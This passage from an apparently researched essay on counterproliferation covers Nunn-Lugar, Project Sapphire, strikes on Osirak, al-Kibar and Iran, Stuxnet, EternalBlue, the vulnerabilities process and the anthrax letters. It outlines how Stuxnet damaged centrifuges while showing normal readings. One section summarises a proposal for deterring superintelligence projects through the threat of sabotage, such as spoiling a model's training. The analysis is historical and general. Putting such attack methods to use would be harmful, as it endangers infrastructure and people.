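In October 1990 Bush refused to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and aid worth more than $500 million a year stopped. The evidence had become stronger, because American officials believed that Pakistan had made bomb cores during a crisis with India that spring. But Washington also needed Pakistan much less after the Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989. The cutoff came too late, because Pakistan could already build a weapon and Khan had begun selling centrifuge technology to Iran. Forcing the Soviet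 army out may have justified continuing the aid during the war, but Pakistan learned that it could have both American aid and a bomb.

### Buying Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Russia's government did not want to spread nuclear weapons, but it could barely pay the people who guarded them. Thousands of Soviet warheads were also in newly independent Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget in the first year on securing and destroying these weapons.

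The Nunn-Lugar programme, formally called Cooperative Threat Reduction, paid for equipment, transport, guards' training and the contractors who cut up missiles. The Pentagon spent roughly $8 billion on it over two decades, and by about 2013 it had reported these totals:

| Item | Approximate total |
|---|---|
| Strategic warheads deactivated | 7,600 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 900 |
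| Missile silos eliminated | 500 |
| Submarine-launched missiles destroyed | 700 |
| Missile submarines dismantled | 33 |
| Heavy bombers eliminated | 155 |

The totals overstate what the money achieved. A "deactivated" warhead had been removed from its missile or bomber, but not necessarily destroyed. Russia had also agreed to scrap many of these missiles under the 1991 START arms treaty, and some were too old to keep. American money helped Russia scrap them sooner and more safely. Some of the money was wasted. The Pentagon spent about $95 million on a plant to dispose of liquid rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites.

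The clearest success was outside Russia. Robichaud describes in Asterisk how Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on their soil in exchange for economic and security assistance. The last warheads left in November 1996. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so none of the three could easily have used the strategic missiles at first, but Ukraine had engineers who could eventually have made them usable. In December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect the three countries' borders. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, so another government in Ukraine's position would probably ask for much more than a promise.

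### Project Sapphire and the uranium deal

Kazakhstan had also inherited about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the Soviet Union had made for submarine fuel. It was at a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, behind weak fences and a padlocked door. The Kazakh government told an American diplomat, Andy Weber, about the material, and in early 1994 an engineer from Oak Ridge took samples that confirmed it was about 90 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms for a bomb, so this was enough for about two dozen bombs.

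That October a team of 31 Americans arrived to repack it. They worked 12-hour days, six days a week, and moved the uranium from more than 1,000 containers into 448 shipping drums. In November, military transport planes carried the drums to the United States, and trucks took them to Oak Ridge. The operation was called Project Sapphire. Kazakhstan received less than $30 million in cash and goods, or under $1.3 million for each potential bomb.

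Project Sapphire was quick because Kazakhstan wanted the uranium gone and the Americans could take all of it. Russia had far too much to remove this way. In 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, proposed that the United States buy Russian bomb uranium to fuel power stations. The two governments signed an agreement in 1993. Russian plants diluted the uranium to about 4 or 5 per cent uranium-235, which is useless for a bomb but suitable for most reactors.

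By December 2013 Russia had converted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel, enough for about 20,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each, and earned about $17 billion. For much of the time the programme ran, the fuel supplied around a tenth of America's electricity, so power companies' customers covered most of the cost. Few other controls on dangerous technology have made money for both sides. The arrangement depended on uranium having a civilian use. Attempts to dispose of plutonium were much less successful because reactor fuel made from it costs more than ordinary fuel.

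### Jobs for weapons scientists

Western governments also worried that unpaid Soviet scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which opened in 1994. It gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research, as did a similar centre in Ukraine. The money reached tens of thousands of people, including some who had worked for Biopreparat. The US Department of Energy also ran its own programmes.

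*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, provided some of the best evidence on whether the grants worked. They surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20 per cent said they would consider working for at least a year in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, whereas Russian grants made no such difference.

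The survey asked what scientists would consider, not what they would do. A physicist might imagine a well-paid year of teaching in Tehran without intending to build a bomb. Others may have hidden their interest because they did not trust the interviewers. The comparison between scientists with and without Western grants is also uncertain, because those who applied may already have preferred to work with the West. Still, scientists with grants were less willing to consider such work, and even a small effect would be useful if it kept a few of the most knowledgeable people at home.

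The grants often went to the wrong people. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office examined 97 projects in one Energy Department programme and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 people paid had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at several institutes said the money helped them recruit young scientists, so the programme may have strengthened some of the institutes it was meant to draw people away from.

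### What stayed closed

Russia was much more willing to show Americans what it was scrapping than what it was keeping. It never allowed them to monitor the dismantling of its warheads, and no inspection arrangement covered its thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. American money improved security at many storage sites, but Russian officials refused access to some of the most sensitive buildings. Russia's military biological laboratories also stayed closed to outsiders, although scientists at many of the former Biopreparat institutes worked with Western partners.

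The United States spent more than $300 million on a fortified store for bomb material at Mayak in the Urals. Russia put about 25 tonnes of plutonium there, half of what the store could hold. The two governments never agreed on how Americans could check that the plutonium came from weapons. In a separate agreement in 2000, each country committed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 without having disposed of its 34 tonnes.

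Cooperation between the United States and Russia was already ending before they fell out over Ukraine. By the 2000s high oil prices had made Russia much less dependent on American money. Its officials disliked having foreigners at military sites and resented terms that protected American contractors from almost all liability for accidents. In October 2012 Russia said it would not renew the main Nunn-Lugar agreement on its existing terms, and the agreement expired in June 2013. The narrower agreement that replaced it did not include the Russian defence ministry.

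After Russia seized Crimea, the United States suspended some nuclear cooperation and Congress restricted funding for more. In December 2014 Russian officials told American officials that they would end most of the remaining joint work on protecting nuclear material in Russia. They said Russia would pay for the security itself, but American experts could no longer visit most of the sites to check whether it did.

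## Sabotage and military attack

Bombing or sabotage may end a weapons programme that a government refuses to give up in response to threats or money. Attackers can wreck buildings and machines and kill the people who run them. Stocks of uranium or plutonium are harder to get rid of, because an explosion may only bury or scatter them, and the owner may have moved them beforehand. An attack can't destroy the knowledge of hundreds of engineers, and it may give the government a stronger reason to want the weapon.

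Some states have also tried to destroy a programme's knowledge by killing its scientists. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries had targeted scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes, counting threats and captures as well as killings. Killing scientists should do the most damage when a programme depends on a few people. Iraq's reactor project continued after assassins killed three of its scientists around 1980.

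### Sixteen attacks

After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps set out to list every attack on a nuclear programme since 1941, along with the attacks that governments seriously considered and abandoned. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) summarises their results. For the 16 attacks they studied, from 1942 to 2007, they asked whether the damage had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb.

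Peacetime attacks on nuclear programs caused modest delays. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because the bombers often missed or the planners didn't know which buildings mattered. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, but set production back by only a few months. Attacks worked best when the target was still years from a weapon, which is also when the legal case for attacking is weakest. Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two true peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, so the evidence that peacetime attacks cause delay is weak.

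In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack a country's nuclear program, or consider attacking it, if they had a history of violent conflict with that country or if it was a dictatorship. Fear of retaliation or condemnation did not seem to hold them back. Another team later re-ran the analysis and got the same figure for violent conflict, which rules out a calculation error but not a problem with the data.

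The abandoned attacks make the finding about retaliation harder to accept. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at the last minute in the 1980s, partly for fear of international condemnation. The United States considered bombing China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but decided against it both times because the military consequences would be too severe.

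In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries fired on each other's territory in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak, for its nuclear centre near Baghdad. Saddam Hussein publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel failed to persuade France to cancel the sale, and in April 1979 its agents blew up a warehouse on the French coast, damaging the reactor's core, which was stored there. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it had started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

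Osirak would have been a poor source of bomb material. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made. At about 6 kilograms a bomb, they imply very different dates:

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 6 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 9 months |
| France | 4 kg | 18 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 3 years |
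| CIA | 1 kg | 6 years |

Even the slowest of these assumes that nobody noticed. French technicians worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors visited regularly. To make enough material for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. If anyone had noticed, France could have stopped supplying fuel.

After the American invasion of 2003, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Iraqi nuclear scientists, who said their programme had been drifting before the Osirak raid, without clear orders or the facilities it needed. Her *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the raid prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. In an earlier article, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011), she writes that this programme began in September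 1981, three months after the raid, with its own staff, ample money and a clear mandate from Saddam. Saddam also released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention to work on it and eventually run it.

Reiter gives the usual figures for the growth, from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. These figures may be unreliable. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who had defected, gave the same numbers on American television in 2003, and David Albright, who had once written an article with him, came to think that he exaggerated his experiences in Iraq. There is much better evidence for the growth itself. Arms Control Wonk (2005) reports that American investigators who searched Iraq after 2003 also found that the loss of the reactor had pushed the country towards secret enrichment.

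Defenders of the raid reply that it delayed Iraq's programme. The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* argues that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and that the inspections that followed ended the programme. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's ablest defender, says that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which was much harder. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the new route was slower, and Carpenter and Grufman note in their summary of her article that secrecy also slowed the work.

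But the time gained was useful only because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have planned on. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, and Jafar expected enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Reiter also doubts that Iraq would have had a weapon by 1991 without the raid, because its engineers had not solved several design problems. Saddam had been telling his aides since the late 1970s that he wanted the bomb, so he might eventually have started a secret programme anyway. The raid seems to have made him start sooner, and to have moved the work from a reactor with many foreign technicians to sites that no inspector knew about.

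### Syria's hidden reactor

Syria's reactor was a better target. American satellites had photographed a large square building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, but analysts couldn't tell what it was for. According to the best-known account, by David Makovsky in the *New Yorker* in 2012, Israeli agents in Vienna copied the contents of a computer in March 2007. It belonged to Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. They found photographs taken inside the building that showed North Koreans at the site and a reactor like the one that made North Korea's plutonium.

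Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. The CIA was confident that the building was a reactor but had found no plant for separating plutonium, so it had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush refused because he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before it began operating.

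Syria bulldozed the ruins and denied that there had been a reactor. Israel said nothing officially until 2018, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Few governments condemned the raid. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008, found particles of processed uranium, and concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

Assad never rebuilt the al-Kibar reactor. North Korea had supplied the expertise. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by former State Department official Bennett Ramberg, suggests that force can end a programme when the country lacks the scientific capacity to start again. Iraq, by contrast, had oil money and its own nuclear scientists. Syria also had to expect that foreign agencies would look hard for a second site. Civil war broke out in 2011, and Islamic State later occupied the area around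 al-Kibar, so it's impossible to say how long the raid alone would have kept Syria from trying again.

### How Stuxnet broke centrifuges

Stuxnet was a computer program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted making it. The plant's control network had no connection to the internet, so the attackers had to get the program in by other means, probably on USB sticks or the laptops of Iranian contractors. It then worked roughly as follows:

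1. It spread between Windows computers, using four flaws that Microsoft did not know about.
2. It looked for software that engineers used to program Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery.
3. It checked what each controller was connected to, and did nothing unless it found the particular equipment that set the speed of the centrifuges' motors.
4. After watching normal operation for some time, it raised the speed from about 1,064 revolutions a second to 1,410 for 15 minutes. That was close to the most that the aluminium rotors could stand.
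5. About 27 days later it slowed the motors almost to a stop for 50 minutes. A rotor shakes violently as it passes through certain speeds, and can hit its casing.
6. Throughout the attack, the screens in the control room showed normal speeds.

An earlier version closed valves instead, so that gas built up inside the centrifuges. Both versions were meant to make the damage look like the result of bad parts or careless work. The program eventually spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant, and a security company in Belarus identified it in June 2010.

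The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, when it had nearly 9,000 installed. This is a rough measure of Stuxnet's damage, because IAEA inspectors could count the machines Iran removed but could not see why they had failed, and Iran's centrifuges often broke for other reasons. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that software had caused trouble in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

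It's less clear that Stuxnet slowed enrichment. The number of centrifuges in use fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010. Yet the plant's monthly output of enriched uranium rose that winter, because Iran got more out of the machines that still worked. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the attack had done little harm and may have helped Iran by exposing its weaknesses. American officials had told the *New York Times* that cyberattacks set Iran back 18 months to two years, but Ramberg thinks the delay was a matter of months.

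Output might have grown faster without the attack, and Iran used up scarce parts on replacements, so Barzashka probably goes too far. But a delay of months fits the production figures better than one of two years. For comparison, under its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium. The United States left that agreement in 2018.

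### Iran after June 2025

Iran then expanded its programme again. In April 2021, days after an explosion that it blamed on Israel cut the power at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. By 13 June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of this material, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, that would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade is already done at 60 per cent.

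American officials maintained that Iran had not resumed work on the weapon itself since 2003. Israeli officials were more worried, and in early 2025 intelligence apparently showed a team of Iranian scientists looking into a quicker, cruder design, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. A state this close to a bomb may hope its enemies will leave it alone for fear that an attack would push it to finish one. But *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) points out that being so close can also provoke an attack.

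On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian missile bases, nuclear sites, scientists and officers. Chatham House's *Israel’s strikes might accelerate Iran’s race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) gives an early account. American B-2 bombers joined the attack on the night of 21 June, dropping the largest bunker-busting bombs in the US arsenal, mainly to reach Fordow, the enrichment plant inside a mountain. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that Iran's nuclear programme had been delayed by a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July that the delay was one to two years.

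NIAC's *Assessing the Fallout of Israel-U.S. Strikes on Iran*, from an Iranian-American group that opposed the attack, concluded that the programme was badly damaged but far from destroyed. BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War*, from an Israeli think tank, concluded that Iran was unlikely to restart it successfully, "like Iraq and Syria before it". Iraq is an odd example, because it expanded its nuclear weapons programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again from 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again. Ramberg had warned years earlier that attackers would have to strike repeatedly unless inspectors could finish eliminating the programme.

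The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran at the end of June 2025 because of the danger. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but Iran kept them away from the bombed ones. They lost nearly all access after the second war began, and in September 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said they had seen virtually nothing for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

A settlement seemed close in June 2026, when the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). Inspections were a key part of the deal, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). On 24 June Grossi insisted that they were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)). The same day, Iran's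 deputy foreign minister said Iran had no plans to let inspectors in, The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported. In late October the inspectors were still waiting to return (Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA'dan, "İran’da zenginleştirilmiş uranyumu doğrulamak için nükleer tesislere erişim" çağrısı*).

Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence what happened to the uranium. In its report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA still relied on the estimate for 13 June 2025 and said it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Some of it may lie under rubble, and Iran may have moved some, since the whole stock would fit in a few dozen cylinders that a truck could carry. Inspectors also lost track of Iran's centrifuge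 production in 2021, so they can't rule out a small hidden plant. The strikes clearly destroyed a great deal of equipment. Whether they made an Iranian bomb less likely depends on the uranium, any hidden centrifuges and what Iran's leaders decide, and there is little good evidence on any of these.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to restrain AI development. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They worry about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. They argue that a state that built it might dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would sabotage the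 project first. The expectation of sabotage should deter every government from trying.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the AI superpowers already deter each other from seeking dominance through the threat of sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. A rival could start by spying on a developer's staff, then secretly spoil the training of a model or make its chips fail, which the paper compares to Stuxnet. If that didn't work, the rival could openly attack a data centre's computers, cooling or power supply. Missiles would come last, though the paper argues they would probably be unnecessary.

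Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that large AI projects are vulnerable. A data centre with 100,000 chips is as conspicuous as Osirak was, and would be hard to build underground. They estimate that doing so would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Training also goes wrong often enough without interference that engineers might not recognise sabotage.

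That last advantage is a problem for deterrence, however. Stuxnet's makers wanted Iran to blame its own machines, and a government that doesn't know it has been attacked has no reason to change its plans. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller makes a related point about protecting AI projects. A state can hardly deter covert attacks by threatening punishment if it can't tell who attacked it.

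Known attacks and open threats also failed to deter Iraq and Iran. Saddam responded to the Osirak raid with a larger, hidden programme, and Iran kept enriching uranium through two decades of threats, killings and explosions. Fear of attack may have kept other governments from starting a programme, as Miller argues the threat of sanctions did. But Iraq and Iran are closer to the case that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, in which a determined government thinks the prize is worth the risk.

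The attacker also has to assess the target correctly. Israel's estimate of how fast Osirak could make plutonium was eight times the CIA's. An AI project would be even harder to assess. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would require very intrusive monitoring.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand inspections of each other's projects, and so spare ordinary data centres. They also want rivals to agree in advance on what each level of attack means, to build large data centres far from cities, and to promise not to fortify them. They model that promise on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. Inspections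 would help a great deal if both sides accepted them before anyone attacked, but Iran's experience suggests that they would be much harder to get afterwards.

The greatest difference from the nuclear cases is that the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Israel's targets in 1981, 2007 and 2025 could not do. In Fuhrmann's survey, the only country to attack the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state was Iraq, which fired Scud missiles at Israel's reactor in 1991 and missed. The Soviet Union seriously considered bombing China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test, but decided against it. A government might take more risks to stop a superintelligence than to stop a few more bombs, but it would have to be very sure that the rival project was about to succeed. Sabotage would also have to come before training finished, because the developer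 could copy the completed model to another site, where it would be as hard to find as Iran's uranium.

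## Technology that spread from the agencies and their own governments

Governments that try to control a dangerous technology usually have it themselves, and it has sometimes spread from them. They gave nuclear technology away as a matter of policy. Thieves took the NSA's hacking tools. Insiders have sold software and probably stolen germs from their workplaces, as Fuchs and Hall took the bomb's design from Los Alamos.

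### Atoms for Peace

President Dwight Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace at the United Nations in December 1953. American officials thought other countries would learn nuclear science anyway, and wanted them to learn it from the United States rather than the Soviet Union. From 1955, foreign scientists trained at Argonne, a government laboratory near Chicago, and more than two dozen countries acquired American research reactors. At a UN conference in Geneva in August 1955, scientists openly described how to separate plutonium from used fuel. By the 1960s, some of the exported reactors ran on bomb-grade uranium. The United States has been helping their owners switch to less enriched uranium since 1978.

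The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor in 1967. In a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann writes that Iran secretly used the reactor for plutonium experiments between 1988 and 1992, long after the government Washington had meant to help had fallen.

### India's Cirus reactor

In 1955 Canada offered India a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States agreed to sell the heavy water it needed. The reactor was named Cirus, for Canada-India Reactor, United States. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes but did not have to admit inspectors. Cirus started up in July 1960. It ran on natural uranium, which India could mine and process itself, so neither supplier could shut it down by withholding fuel.

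India still had to get the plutonium out of the used fuel. It opened a plant for this near Bombay in 1964. The plant used a method American scientists had published, and an American engineering firm had helped prepare its plans. The United States also trained more than 1,000 Indian nuclear scientists and engineers.

In 1970 the United States warned India in writing that even a "peaceful" nuclear explosion would break the heavy-water agreement. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, sent a similar warning the next year, and his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, replied that the question was hypothetical. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from Cirus and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The description had a precedent, because the United States had spent years testing nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas. Canada suspended its nuclear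 aid to India within days.

India might have made the plutonium without help, but probably not by 1974. Dhruva, the larger research reactor it built itself, did not start up until 1985, though Indian leaders might have hurried it if they had not had Cirus.

### Does civil nuclear aid spread weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether India was typical. He compared more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 with the record of weapons programmes. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced a military threat. The result held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He argues that such aid makes a bomb cheaper to build and gives politicians more confidence that their scientists can build one.

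Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, responded to the study in the same journal. In his own research, Kroenig mostly blames a much narrower kind of help, namely help with enriching uranium, separating plutonium or designing a weapon. If he is right, governments can sell power reactors fairly safely as long as they withhold those technologies.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil nuclear agreements, to learn and to have an innocent explanation for its purchases. Most recipients never tried to build a weapon. By Bleek's count, only 17 countries have ever started a weapons programme. Miller, who studied sanctions, argued in 2017 that nuclear power can even make it harder for a country to build a weapon, because its reactors attract attention from foreign intelligence services and it has more to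 lose if suppliers cut it off.

Fuhrmann's finding is more convincing as a claim about capacity than about intentions. Cirus gave India's leaders an option sooner than they would otherwise have had it, but they still had to decide to use it.

Suppliers have tended to act on Kroenig's view. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it, but they could not agree, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The Obama administration instead tried to write restrictions into individual cooperation agreements.

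### The theft of EternalBlue

Besides breaking foreign codes, the NSA breaks into foreign computers. To do this, it looks for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's maker, and writes software called exploits to use them. CyberScoop's *The leaked NSA hacking tool that will wreak havoc* explains that EternalBlue was an exploit for two errors in how older versions of Windows shared files. It let the NSA take over a vulnerable computer without a password and then move to others on the same network.

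The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years. A former employee compared it to "fishing with dynamite" in a Washington Post report, reprinted as the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. At first the exploit crashed so many computers that a senior supervisor had to approve each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft. The same former employee also worried that a target might notice the exploit and turn it against the Pentagon. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that hackers linked to China had been using versions of other NSA tools by March 2016, and had perhaps copied them from an NSA attack.

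In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA exploits online. Nobody has publicly established who was in the group or how it got them. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home a huge quantity of secret files, including many of the same tools, but prosecutors never accused him of supplying the group.

After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. The worst use of it so far by criminals or spies began on 12 May, when a program called WannaCry encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. WannaCry spread by itself and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

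NotPetya followed on 27 June. It started in Ukraine through an update to widely used accounting software and soon reached multinational companies. Columbia SIPA (2022) describes how its makers combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a French researcher's tool that can extract passwords from a computer's memory. With stolen passwords, NotPetya could also infect computers that had Microsoft's patch, so EternalBlue was responsible for only part of the damage. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020).

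Estimates of the damage from WannaCry vary widely. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017) takes its $4 billion figure from the risk-modelling firm Cyence, while other groups expected losses in the hundreds of millions. By July, Reuters (2017) put the figure at $8 billion. Computer Weekly reported that the British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million, mostly for restoring systems. Imperial College London's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions* estimates losses at hospitals at £5.9 million and reports no increase in deaths.

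Cyence and the insurance market Lloyd's made an early estimate that NotPetya cost $850 million, according to ITPro's *Cyber attacks could cost the global economy £40 billion*, and the White House later put the cost at $10 billion. The early estimate is clearly too low, because six large victims together reported losses of about $2.3 billion. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that losses spread to the victims' customers and multiplied the initial fall in profits about fourfold (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*).

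Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American armed forces. The complaint was fair, though Microsoft had written the faulty software and victims of WannaCry had had 59 days to install the repair. They would have had years to do so if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

### Keep it or report it

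The United States has a formal procedure for choosing between using a flaw and reporting it, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The government created it in 2010 but kept it secret until 2014. Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, describes how it is supposed to work:

1. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to a central office and recommends keeping or disclosing it.
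2. The office tells the other agencies within one business day. They include the CIA, which might want to use the flaw, and Homeland Security, which has to protect American networks.
3. Each agency has five days to say how the decision would affect its work. If they disagree, the board votes.
4. If the board votes to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so.
5. If the board votes to keep the flaw, it reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are using it.

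The procedure has large gaps. It exempts from review any flaws that an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement and some that come from foreign partners. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that until 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and did so internally.

Officials have long said that they disclose about 90 per cent of the flaws they review. The only public count is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which reports 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023, including ten flaws that the board had considered in earlier years. It omits the number withheld, and the agencies do not track how many of the 39 flaws the software makers fixed. If the 90 per cent figure still held, the 29 new disclosures would mean that the board withheld only about three new flaws. But the percentage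 is a poor guide to the risk, because a single flaw as serious as the one EternalBlue exploited can matter more than all the others.

A better test is how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. A 2017 RAND study of about 200 zero-days estimated that outsiders would find and disclose 5.7 per cent of a stockpile within a year. Another study that year, co-written by Bruce Schneier, put the annual rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent. If those rates stayed constant, somebody else would have about a 25 per cent chance of finding a given flaw within five years on RAND's figure (1 − 0.943⁵), and a 56 to 67 per cent chance on the other study's. The NSA can usually expect to keep a flaw to itself for years if RAND's estimate is right, but probably can't if the higher one is.

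AI is likely to raise these rates, because it makes flaws easier for everyone to find. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) and the researcher Jason Healey argue that the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the process. The government has also started a programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate how flaws are handled. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that official promises about the programme were overblown, though it could help organisations decide which flaws to repair first.

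### The anthrax letters

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and then to two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died.

The anthrax spores mailed in letters in 2001 belonged to the Ames strain, which came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981. The US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland received the strain, used it in vaccine research and shared it with other laboratories. Some of the colonies that scientists grew from the mailed spores looked unusual, so they developed tests for four mutations found in those colonies. The FBI then collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain from laboratories. Eight contained all four mutations, and investigators traced all eight to one flask at Fort Detrick, RMR-1029.

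Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines, was in charge of the flask. He died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone. The department relied on the scientific evidence, his behaviour and his unexplained late nights in the laboratory. No court tested this evidence. The FBI had already spent years pursuing another former Fort Detrick scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid $5.8 million.

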